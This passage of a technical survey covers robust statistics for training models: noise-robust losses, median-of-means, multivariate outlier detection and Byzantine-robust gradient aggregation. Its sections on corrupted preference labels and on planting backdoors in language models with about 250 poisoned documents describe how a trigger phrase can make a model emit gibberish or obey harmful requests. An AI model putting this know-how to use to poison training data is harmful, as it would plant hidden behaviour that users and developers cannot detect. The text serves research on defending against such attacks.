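These results hold only if the program clips each example's gradient separately. The usual practice is to average the gradients over a batch and clip the average, which gives far weaker protection against contaminated data. If the nine readings form one batch, the average gradient is zero only at their mean, 20.3, so training still ends there, and clipping the average only slows it down.

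Even clipping each example's gradient does not help much against wrong labels. A classifier gives each class a score, converts the scores to probabilities, and usually trains on the cross-entropy loss −log p, where p is the probability of the labeled class. The gradient of this loss with respect to that class's score has magnitude 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, so clipping has no extreme values to reduce. A wrong label to which the network assigns a probability near zero still has close to the maximum influence on the score. Menon and colleagues prove that standard clipping does not, in general, make a classifier robust to label noise.

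They propose a variant that does. It leaves −log p alone when p is above 1/τ and continues it as a straight line in p below that:

loss = log τ + 1 − τp for p ≤ 1/τ.

The gradient with respect to the score then has magnitude τp(1 − p), which goes to zero as p does. This variant is therefore redescending, unlike ordinary clipping, which resembles Huber's loss.

Two later methods also limit the effect of an implausible label. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits the size of the score vector, which caps the loss. It reports that accuracy rose from 68.36% to 86.60% in a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where the chance of a wrong label depended on the image. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) resets the clipping threshold during training. It fits a mixture of two normal distributions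 to the losses and treats the group with larger losses as mislabelled. This should work only until the network memorises the wrong labels, because their losses are then no longer larger.

### Losses for wrong labels

If we could train a classifier by directly minimising its number of mistakes, a few bad examples would have little effect. Lecué and Lerasle point out that m outliers among n examples change the measured error rate of any classifier by at most 2m/n. With 1% outliers, the classifier with the lowest measured error rate is therefore at most 4 percentage points worse on the good data than the best classifier for that data. But minimising the number of mistakes is computationally intractable in general, so people minimise smoother losses such as cross-entropy, which have no upper bound.

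Some smooth losses keep part of this protection. Let L(u, k) be the loss when the network gives the probabilities u and the label is class k. The loss is symmetric if

L(u, 1) + L(u, 2) + … + L(u, K) = C

for every u, where K is the number of classes and C is a constant. Suppose someone replaces a share η of the labels by other classes chosen at random. For an example of true class y, the expected loss is

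(1 − η) L(u, y) + (η/(K − 1)) Σ_{k≠y} L(u, k).

By symmetry the sum equals C − L(u, y), so the expected loss becomes

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) L(u, y) + ηC/(K − 1).

If label errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the expected value of a symmetric loss (one whose sum over all possible labels is constant) on the noisy data equals the clean loss times a factor, plus a constant. As long as the factor is positive, the same network minimises both the noisy and the clean loss. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) gives the resulting limit as η < (K − 1)/K, where η is the fraction of wrong labels and K is the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 90%, because the errors are divided among nine wrong classes and the right class remains the most common label.

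The absolute error is symmetric because it equals 2(1 − p), which adds up to the constant 2(K − 1) over all K classes. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved the result for multi-class problems. In its experiments, absolute error was robust and cross-entropy was sensitive, but absolute error trained slowly. The next table shows why by giving the pull on the score of the labelled class, with the absolute error halved to put it on the same scale. Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, is a compromise between the two, shown here with q = 0.7.

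| Probability p of the labelled class | Cross-entropy | Menon's variant, τ = 10 | Generalised cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

An untrained network with 100 classes gives each a probability of about 0.01. With absolute error, each example's gradient is then about a hundredth of what it would be with cross-entropy. The loss shrinks the gradient for correct labels that the network has yet to learn as well as for wrong labels, because the network gives both a low probability.

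One can make any loss symmetric. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, study losses of the form

L(u, t) − (τ/(K − 1)) Σ_{i≠t} L(u, i),

where t is the label and τ is now a constant that sets how much the other classes count. Adding this up over all t gives (1 − τ) Σ L(u, i), which is zero when τ = 1. Applied to cross-entropy, this yields minus the score of the labelled class plus the average score of the others, which is linear in the scores and has no lower bound. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a linear loss of this kind, the unhinged loss, is essentially the only convex symmetric loss for several classes. Anyone who wants a symmetric loss with a floor therefore has to accept one that is not convex, which makes training harder.

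A weaker condition, called asymmetry, also suffices. Each class is given a weight, such as the share of labels naming it at a particular input, and the class with the largest weight must alone determine which prediction minimises the weighted loss. Predicting the correct class then minimises the loss whenever that class has the largest share of the labels, even if the errors favour some wrong classes over others.

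This theory concerns expected loss, and cross-entropy also does reasonably well in expectation. With unlimited data, ten classes and 40% random errors, a sufficiently flexible network would learn to give the right class a probability of 60% and each other class 4.4%, so its top choice would be correct. Problems arise in practice because the training set is finite. A network that memorises every wrong label brings the absolute error on the training set to zero, so the symmetry of that loss does not prevent memorising.

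Hu and Ma trained networks on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, using generalised cross-entropy and a leading asymmetric loss. Test accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell in several of the noisy settings as the networks began to fit the wrong labels. Their own remedy combines two losses and did better than either alone on labels with real human errors. It still requires correct labels to dominate among images of the same kind. If most annotators mistake huskies for wolves, no choice of loss will correct the error.

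### Median-of-means

Unlike the losses above, which treat each example separately, median-of-means works on groups of examples. To estimate a mean, it splits the data into b blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Splitting the nine readings, with the misprint, into three blocks in the order listed gives averages of 9.77, 10.03 and 41.1, so the estimate is 10.03. A second such misprint in another block would make the estimate far too high. With one block the estimate is the mean of the readings, and with nine blocks it is their median.

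The method was designed mainly for heavy-tailed data. If the data have standard deviation σ, the average of a block of n/b observations has standard deviation σ√(b/n). By Chebyshev's inequality, this average misses the true mean by more than 2σ√(b/n) with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the block averages do, which has probability at most e^(−b/8). With 10,000 observations and 111 blocks, the error is at most 0.21σ except about one time in a million. For the ordinary mean, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the error is at most 10σ at that level of confidence.

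Training needs one more idea, because a loss has no meaning until one has a network to evaluate. Lecué and Lerasle compare two candidates at a time. They compute the average difference in loss within each block and let the median block decide. Huang and Lederer (2021), in *DeepMoM*, apply this to neural networks:

1. Draw a random batch of examples and split it into blocks.
2. For each block, compute the average loss of network A minus that of network B.
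3. Find the block with the median difference, and take a gradient step that lowers A's loss on that block.
4. Find the median block again, and take a step that lowers B's loss on it.
5. Repeat, and return A.

A has to perform at least as well as B on a typical block. In one simulation, Huang and Lederer generated 1,000 examples with 50 inputs, used half for training, and replaced the noise in some responses with values three to five times the largest true response. The table gives prediction errors relative to their method's error on clean data.

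| Bad responses | DeepMoM | Absolute loss | Huber's loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.22 | 12.09 | 7.36 | 17.42 |
| 15% | 1.48 | 26.81 | 33.69 | 72.21 |
| 25% | 2.47 | 80.34 | 68.76 | 121.58 |

The failure of the absolute and Huber losses is consistent with the example of the extra ReLU unit. The network had about 12,800 parameters and only 500 training examples, so it could fit the outliers individually, and a bounded gradient only slows that fitting. The gap was much smaller when the inputs were contaminated instead, at 1.37 against 1.66 to 1.90 with a quarter of them bad.

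The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Huang and Lederer chose both the number of blocks and Huber's cut-off to give the smallest test error, which nobody can do in practice, but they considered only cut-offs at or above the 75th percentile of the responses' absolute values, far larger than the noise. On real data from 2,597 tumour samples of seven cancer types, they chose the number of blocks by cross-validation, and the method classified 91.5% correctly, compared with 78.1% for cross-entropy.

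Blocks also become less useful as contamination grows. A block of s examples is clean with probability (1 − ε)^s, and more than half of the blocks have to be clean. At 5% contamination, blocks can hold up to 13 examples. At 25% they can hold only two, so taking the median block is not much different from taking the median example, and most of the efficiency of averaging is lost.

### Corrupted preferences

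Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, usually with the same Bradley–Terry formula used to rank chatbots on leaderboards. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores, so errors in the comparisons can change its behaviour.

Errors in preference data are easy to make and hard to notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between answers and then justify their choices. In 200 of the trials, Wu secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by reading through the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the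 examples.

Wu trained reward models on a public preference dataset after randomly swapping a share of the labels. For a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, while a model with 2 billion parameters reached the same drop at 32.6%. Accuracy hardly changed, falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

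If annotators prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, randomly swapping 16.3% of the labels reduces this to 77%. The corresponding difference in score, the log-odds, falls from 2.20 to 1.21, but A still scores higher. Randomly swapping less than 50% of the labels shrinks the gaps between scores without reversing them. A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, since halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

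Wu's test of the scores in use is therefore more informative. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the unswapped labels then scored the selected answers. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and it vanished at 50%. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers it could choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The model trained on the unswapped labels was an imperfect standard, because the 50 participants agreed with those labels only 56% of the time.

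Which labels are wrong matters more than how many. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the widest gaps or on those with the narrowest. The smaller model changed its preference in 23% of cases when the clear pairs were swapped and in 40% when the close pairs were, almost as many as the 44% for labels that were half random. Swapping the close pairs had this effect because it made every label among them wrong. People are likely to make errors on such pairs, and the language models that Wu tested as judges also accepted a false account of their choice more often when their preference had been weak.

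If the rate η of random swaps is known, one can correct the loss. Let ℓ(m) be the loss on a pair whose labelled answer leads by m. The corrected loss is

[(1 − η) ℓ(m) − η ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2η),

and its average over random swaps is exactly the loss on the clean label. But this relies on the same η for every pair, which is false if the errors cluster on close calls. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) accordingly proposes a robust loss that depends on the individual example. Wu doubts that any correction of this type is enough, because people's preferences shift systematically with the way a question is put, and such errors do not average out.

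### A few hundred poisoned documents

Language models learn from huge quantities of public text, and an attacker could write some of it to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because the attacker would have to write an enormous amount of text to make up 0.1% of their training data.

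In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities showed that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data to poison it. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tested a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not.

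| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, 0.1% of the text would have been about 155,000 documents. The same number of bad documents was enough for the smallest and largest models, so the share required fell by a factor of more than 20. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned already trained models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of bad examples required. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

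A breakdown point expressed as a fraction is not useful here because it compares the bad examples with all the others, most of which are irrelevant. A network's response to a rare input depends mainly on the few training examples that resemble it. If a backdoor trigger occurs in 250 poisoned documents and no clean ones, all the evidence about what follows it is bad, regardless of the size of the training set.

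Suppose the extra ReLU unit is active for m of n training examples. By the influence formula, each of these m examples moves the weight w by its gradient divided by the product of n and the curvature of the average loss in w. Only these m examples contribute to the curvature, so it is proportional to m/n. The factors of n cancel, so each example's effect is proportional to 1/m. Adding a million clean readings at settings 1 to 8 would leave the prediction at setting 9 just as wrong, but a few clean readings at setting 9 would let Huber's loss correct it.

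In real networks, inputs share weights, so training on some inputs can change the model's response to others. In experiments with another backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect, even though the text was unrelated to the trigger. Some minimum exposure also seems necessary, since 100 poisoned documents were not enough.

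The study does not show how much risk these backdoors pose to users. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. They tried only simple behaviours, and their largest model, at 13 billion parameters, is small compared with today's leading models. The results do not suggest that larger models need many more poisoned documents, but nobody has shown that the number stays near 250 for them.

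Robust losses offer little protection against this kind of attack. Trimming the 1% of documents with the largest losses would remove thousands of times as much text as the attacker wrote. It might remove gibberish, which no model can predict well, but it would also discard text in rare languages and on unusual subjects, where clean examples are scarce and a few bad ones do the most harm.

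## Many variables: robust means, covariances and gradients

Clipping and trimming treat a training example according to one number, the size of its loss or gradient. But a gradient is a long list of numbers, as is a chemical spectrum or a genetic profile. A group of bad lists can greatly distort an estimate even when each one looks normal in every entry and in overall size.

### Why one variable at a time fails

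In the earlier example, there are 10,000 independent normal variables with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and 10% of the observations are bad. Shifts of 0.14 in the separate medians can then combine into an error of 14.

The bad observations need not be extreme. Suppose each equals 1 in every variable. Each value is then one standard deviation from the centre, so checking the variables one at a time would not flag it. The observation's overall distance from the centre is √10,000 = 100, which is also typical of a good observation, because the squares of a good observation's values average 1. The bad observations are unusual only because all their values have the same sign.

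The L1-median, or geometric median, treats the variables together. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the observations. Every observation pulls on it equally hard, and its breakdown point is one half. However, the pulls of the good observations point in all directions and mostly cancel, while those of the bad ones add up. If the estimate has moved a distance s towards the bad observations, the pulls balance when

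0.9 · s/√(10,000 + s²) = 0.1,

which gives s = 11.2. The table compares four estimates, assuming unlimited data.

| Estimate of the centre | Error if every bad value is 1 | Error if every bad value is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0 | 100 |
| Mean of each variable, 10% trimmed at each end | 12.5 | 21.3 |
| Median of each variable | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| L1-median | 11.2 | 11.2 |

When the bad values are all 1, the three robust estimates do worse than the mean. Their errors stay bounded however far away the bad values move, but *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* notes that the worst error of both the L1-median and the separate medians is of order ε√d for d variables and contamination fraction ε.

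Adding up each observation's values and dividing by 100 would expose the problem, because the results for the good observations follow a standard normal distribution, while every bad observation gives 100. But it is hard to find the right combination of variables without knowing what the bad data look like.

### Robust covariance and robust distances

Daszykowski and colleagues' 2007 review for chemometricians lists the L1-median, robust covariance, robust Mahalanobis distance, projection pursuit and robust principal components among its keywords. Most of these are used to find unusual combinations of variables.

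The Mahalanobis distance of an observation x from a centre μ is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix. It measures distance relative to how the data vary in each direction. For two standardised variables with correlation 0.9, the point (2, 2) has distance 2.1 and the point (2, −2) has distance 8.9, although each coordinate is two standard deviations from its mean in both cases. The usual cut-off for two normal variables is 2.7.

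With the ordinary mean and covariance, a group of outliers can stretch Σ in its direction and so mask itself. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) avoids this by using the h observations out of n whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact h. Their mean estimates the centre, and a multiple of their covariance estimates the scatter. The standard algorithm uses the concentration steps of least trimmed squares, with distances in place of residuals.

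*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* reports that h = 0.75n gives a breakdown point of about 25%, as it does for least trimmed squares. A final step recomputes the estimates from all observations within the cut-off. With ten normally distributed variables, the recomputed estimates are 94% efficient for the centre and 88% efficient for the scatter.

The same paper describes 677 metal parts from a new Philips production line, each with nine measurements. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances showed only a few isolated outliers. Distances based on the MCD showed that parts 491 to 565 deviated strongly as a group, and that something had changed after the first 100 parts. The company's engineers investigated and interpreted both findings.

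### Projection pursuit and robust principal components

The MCD works only if h is larger than the number of variables, because otherwise the covariance matrix of every subset has a determinant of zero. Chemists may have spectra measured at 750 wavelengths for only 180 samples, so they usually reduce the number of variables first, with principal component analysis. The first component is the direction in which the data have the largest variance, the next is the direction at right angles to it with the largest remaining variance, and so on. A few outliers can dominate these variances and turn the components towards themselves.

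Projection pursuit replaces the variance with a robust measure of spread, such as the median absolute deviation, and searches for the directions that maximise it. ROBPCA, a method from 2005, combines the two approaches by using projections to reduce the data to a few dimensions and then applying ideas from the MCD to the reduced data. It gives each observation a score distance, which measures how unusual it is within the space of the chosen components, and an orthogonal distance, which measures how far it lies from that space.

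*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* applies ROBPCA to X-ray spectra of 180 pieces of archaeological glass at 750 wavelengths, keeping three components. Classical principal components showed no large outliers, but ROBPCA separated pieces 143 to 179, about a fifth of the data, from the majority. It later emerged that someone had cleaned the detector's window before the last 38 measurements, so it absorbed less radiation and the intensities rose. ROBPCA also flagged ten pieces that were measured correctly but had an unusually high calcium content.

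These methods differ in which transformations they respect. A method respects a transformation if transforming the data and then estimating gives the same answer as estimating and then transforming the result.

| Method | What it computes | Transformations it respects |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each variable | A centre | Shifts, and a change of unit in any variable |
| L1-median | A centre | Shifts, rotations, and one change of unit common to all variables |
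| MCD | A centre and a covariance matrix | Shifts and all invertible linear transformations |
| ROBPCA | A centre and a few directions | Shifts and rotations |

Converting one variable from grams to milligrams therefore changes the L1-median, and converting the result back does not recover the original L1-median. The same conversion leaves every robust Mahalanobis distance based on the MCD unchanged. ROBPCA depends on the units, but so do classical principal components, so this is not a disadvantage of ROBPCA relative to classical PCA.

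### When single cells are bad

All these methods except the separate medians need most rows of the data table to be clean. With 100 variables and a 5% chance of error in each cell, only 0.6% of rows are clean. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* calculates that with 100 inputs and two responses, even a 1% chance of error in each cell leaves 64% of rows with at least one error.

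Respecting all linear transformations is then a drawback. A rotation turns every variable into a mixture of the old ones, so one bad cell contaminates its whole row. To keep the good cells in a row, a method has to work with the original variables.

The cellwise MCD does this by estimating the centre, the covariance and a table of flags together. It maximises the normal likelihood of the unflagged cells minus a penalty for each flag. By default, at least 75% of the cells in each column must stay unflagged. Centofanti, Dağıdır and colleagues (2026) use it in *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis* to estimate the centre and covariance of each class in a classification problem. They then apply the same criterion to new cases, flagging a cell if it lies more than about 2.6 standard deviations from the value predicted from the row's other unflagged cells. They flag the worst cell, recompute the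 predictions and repeat.

Consider three standardised variables with correlations of 0.9 and the row (2, −2, 2).

| Cell | Value predicted from the other two | Distance from prediction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| −2 | 1.9 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.2 |

All three cells are beyond the cut-off, but the method flags only the −2. Once that cell is removed, each of the remaining two predicts 1.8 for the other, within half a standard deviation of the actual 2. With only the first two variables, the row would not show which cell was wrong.

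In classification, flagging enough cells can make a case fit any class. Centofanti and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from a class's score for each flagged cell. The penalty is larger if bad cells are rare in that variable and class, or if the value is very far from the class centre. A case that needs one flag to fit one class and two to fit another will usually be assigned to the first.

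The regression method in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*, published in October 2026, handles bad cells, bad rows and missing values together. It first approximates the table by a few components, using one bounded loss inside another. The inner loss limits how much a single cell can add to its row's total deviation, so one extreme cell can't make an otherwise good row count as bad. The outer loss limits how much each row can add to the whole. The method then estimates a covariance matrix from the approximation and the remaining variation, and computes the regression from that matrix with a penalty on large coefficients. The paper also proves that the method's bootstrap confidence intervals have the right coverage in large samples, which addresses the complaint that robust methods lacked trustworthy standard errors. So far, only its inventors have tested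 the method.

### Accurate estimates that nobody could compute

Tukey's median, an estimator from the 1970s, already avoids the factor of √d for bad rows. It is the point with the greatest Tukey depth, which is the smallest share of the data on one side of any plane through the point.

Its accuracy for normal data follows from a short argument. With 10% contamination, every plane through the true centre has half of the good data on each side, so the centre has a depth of at least 0.45. Now take a point at distance s from the centre, and the plane through it at right angles to the line from the centre. Beyond that plane lie at most 0.9Φ(−s) of good data and 0.1 of bad data, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The point can be the deepest only if

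0.9Φ(−s) + 0.1 ≥ 0.45,

which means s ≤ 0.28. This holds for any number of variables, including the 10,000 for which the separate medians could be off by 14.

Computing Tukey's median is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every data set. Checking a fine enough grid of directions takes on the order of 2^d steps for d variables, or about 10³⁰ steps for 100 variables. The usual shortcuts become less accurate as the number of variables grows. Huber wrote in 1997 that a practical method should handle a regression on a matrix of roughly 2,000 by 50, and that this seemed to rule out all the recent proposals.

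In 2016 two groups of computer scientists found methods that run in polynomial time. The error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's method grows only with √log d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave a method whose error does not depend on d. Both methods assume that the good data come from a well-behaved distribution, such as the normal, which makes the problem much easier than finding Tukey's median for arbitrary data.

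### Filtering

The methods work because bad data cannot move the mean far without also increasing the variance in some direction. Suppose 90% of the data are good and 10% are bad, both groups have variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are a distance a apart. The bad data then shift the mean by 0.1a and raise the variance along the line between the centres by 0.1 × 0.9 × a².

| Distance a of the bad data | Shift of the mean | Variance in that direction |
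|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 901 |

Bad points scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from good ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel, so there is no need to find them. The filtering algorithm looks only for bad points that act together:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
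3. If this variance is about what clean data would have, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction, remove those further out than clean data would reach, and go back to step 1.

In the example where all 10,000 variables equal 1 in the bad observations, step 2 finds a variance of about 901 and step 4 removes every bad observation at once. The case a = 3 is harder because the good and bad data overlap. About 5.2% of all points lie more than 3 from the good centre, compared with 0.27% for normal data. Removing them eliminates half of the bad points and very few good ones. The variance falls from 1.81 to 1.18 and the error of the mean from 0.30 to 0.12, but more than 5% of the remaining data are still bad.

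Some versions reduce the weights of suspicious points instead of removing them. If the good data have bounded variance but may have heavy tails, there is no reliable limit to how far out a good point can lie. In this case, a randomised version removes each of the outermost points with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean in the chosen direction. On average, it removes at least as many bad points as good ones.

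### Stability

The algorithm returns the mean once no direction has excess variance, so its guarantee requires that an unremarkable variance implies an accurate mean. This is true if the good data are stable. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* defines a set of good points with true mean μ and variance 1 as (ε, δ)-stable if, after deleting any share of up to ε of the points, the following hold in every direction:

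- the mean of the rest is within δ of μ;
- the average squared distance of the rest from μ is within δ²/ε of 1.

In a large normal sample with ε = 10%, deleting the lowest tenth in some direction raises the mean by 0.195. Deleting the tenth furthest from the centre in that direction lowers the average squared distance by 0.377, just within the limit of δ²/ε = 0.195²/0.1 = 0.380. The sample is therefore stable with δ = 0.195.

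Stability prevents an adversary from hiding the extra variance by deleting good points. Let D be the distance between the mean of the remaining good points and the mean of the bad ones. In the direction joining these means, the total variance is at least

(1 − ε)(1 − δ²/ε) + ε(1 − ε)D²,

up to a small correction, because the bad points' own variance cannot be negative. If the algorithm finds no variance above 1 + λ, this expression is at most 1 + λ, which limits D. The bad points move the mean by εD, and the bound on D makes the total error at most a constant times δ + √(ελ).

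The part of stability that concerns the mean is called resilience, and it explains why the problem is solvable. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) gives the argument. If two distributions differ in at most a share η of their probability, deleting a share η from each can leave the same distribution. If neither deletion moves the mean by more than ρ, the two means are at most 2ρ apart. We can therefore estimate the true mean by choosing any resilient distribution close to the observed data and taking its mean. With 10% contamination, the chosen distribution and the true one may differ by up to 20%. Deleting 20% of a normal distribution moves its mean by at most 0.35, so the error is at most 0.70, whatever the number of variables.

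Stability also determines the error rates. The values below leave out constant factors.

| Good data | Order of the smallest possible error | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal with variance 1 | ε | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Variance 1, tails no heavier than normal | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The filter achieves the rates in the last two rows, and for normal data it achieves ε√log(1/ε). The √ε error for bounded variance is unavoidable. For example, when ε = 0.01, a distribution could have 1% of its probability at a distance of almost 10, which contributes about 1 to the variance and 0.1, or √ε, to the mean. An adversary could delete that 1% from the sample and leave no evidence of it.

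### Tests of the filter

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) tested the filter with 10% bad data and between 100 and 400 variables. The errors of the mean, the L1-median and two other simple methods grew with the number of variables, while the filter was almost as accurate as the mean of the good points alone. The tests used 1,000 observations per variable, or 400,000 for 400 variables, far more than most laboratories have.

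They also used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, whose first two principal components resemble a map of Europe. Adding a small amount of noise destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed data from real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues consider it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. That is reasonable for describing the majority, but researchers studying genetic variation across Europe would want to keep them.

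The theory's thresholds were too conservative to use directly, and a naive version of the filter often removed no outliers. The researchers instead adjusted the threshold until the filter removed roughly a fraction ε of the data, which requires a good estimate of ε.

### Evidence that better is impossible

For normal data, the filter's error exceeds the smallest possible one by a factor of √log(1/ε). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap. They prove that any algorithm that uses only approximate averages of functions of the data, rather than individual observations, needs more than polynomial time to improve substantially on the filter's rate. Nearly all known methods for these problems, including filtering, fit this description or have a version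 that does. The proof doesn't cover algorithms outside this class, which might do better.

The gap depends on the adversary's power to delete good data. If the adversary can only add bad data, as in the contamination model, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of order ε.

A milder kind of corruption can make computation even harder. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) studies data in which each observation may go missing with a probability that depends on its value but is at most ε. With enough data, one can estimate the mean as accurately as desired, even if ε exceeds one half. But algorithms based on averages need either exponential time or a sample size that grows like d raised to a power that increases as the target error shrinks.

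Recent work has also simplified the algorithms. One can view filtering as the optimisation problem of choosing weights for the observations, none larger than 1/(n − k), so that the largest variance in any direction is as small as possible. Here k is slightly more than the number of bad observations. The problem is not convex, because changing the weights also moves the mean from which the variance is measured. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) proves that four simple reweighting methods nevertheless find good weights if k/n is below one third. Each step requires only one top eigenvector. Earlier work had shown that above one third such methods can stop at a point arbitrarily far from the best, so they do not cover the full range up to one half.

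The four methods reach the best possible rate without any input about how heavy the tails are, provided the covariance matrix is known or the variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise, the error has an extra term of order √(ε‖Σ‖), where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. At 1% contamination and a largest variance of 1, √(ε‖Σ‖) is 0.1, about five times the filter's rate for normal data with known covariance.

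### An accurate estimate with no narrow confidence set

An estimate can be accurate even though nobody can demonstrate its accuracy. For n normal observations, the best possible error under contamination is of order √(d/n) + ε, and an efficient algorithm can achieve it without knowing ε. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, ask how small a confidence set can be if the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%. The best possible diameter is of order

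1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

With a million observations of 100 variables and no contamination, the estimate has an error of about 0.01, but the confidence set has a diameter of about 0.33, leaving out constants. Halving the diameter would take about 10¹⁸ observations. The set has to be this wide because a normal distribution with a little contamination can closely resemble a normal distribution with a different mean, and the analyst cannot rule out such contamination even when the data look perfect.

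Computing the optimal set is also infeasible with many variables. Algorithms based on averages need a sample size of d raised to a power proportional to m, or exponentially many queries, to reach a diameter of 1/√m. An analyst who can bound ε tightly from outside knowledge, for example by rechecking a random sample of the records, avoids most of this difficulty.

### From robust means to robust training

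Training moves a model's weights against the average gradient of the loss, so replacing that average with a robust mean can make training robust. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* points out that any efficient robust mean estimator works for this.

The nine readings show how training with the median gradient handles a leverage point. Here we again fit a line through the origin to the centred readings, with the last row misprinted as setting 90 and reading 103, the misprint on which Huber's loss failed. Ordinary training stops at the least squares slope of 1.088, where the bad row's upward pull of 44.6 on the slope balances the combined downward pull of the eight good rows. The median of the nine pulls there is −4.2, so training with the median gradient continues and ends at a slope of 0.067, close to the 0.075 for clean data.

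The same idea applies when many machines train one network. Each machine computes a gradient on its share of the data, and a server averages the gradients before updating the weights. One machine that has a faulty chip or is controlled by an attacker can therefore move the weights arbitrarily far. The server can prevent this by instead taking the median or a trimmed mean of each gradient entry across machines.

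These rules are weak for a whole gradient because they treat one variable at a time. Suppose honest gradients have 10,000 entries that vary with standard deviation 1 from machine to machine, and a tenth of the machines coordinate an attack by reporting values one standard deviation too high in every entry, with no noise. As in the first table of this section, the attack shifts the average by a distance of 10, the trimmed mean by 12.5 and the median by 14.

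Krum, a rule from 2017, compares whole gradients and selects the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. With 100 machines, ten of them bad, it counts the 88 nearest. The squared distance between two honest gradients is about 20,000, as is the distance between an honest and a bad one. But the ten bad gradients are identical, so their sums are smaller and Krum selects one of them.

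| Gradient | Neighbours at distance zero | Neighbours at squared distance 20,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 88 | 1.76 million |
| Bad | 9 | 79 | 1.58 million |

Krum therefore selects a bad gradient, with an error of 100. It does protect against bad gradients that are far from all the honest ones, but even then it returns a single machine's gradient, so it loses the benefit of averaging.

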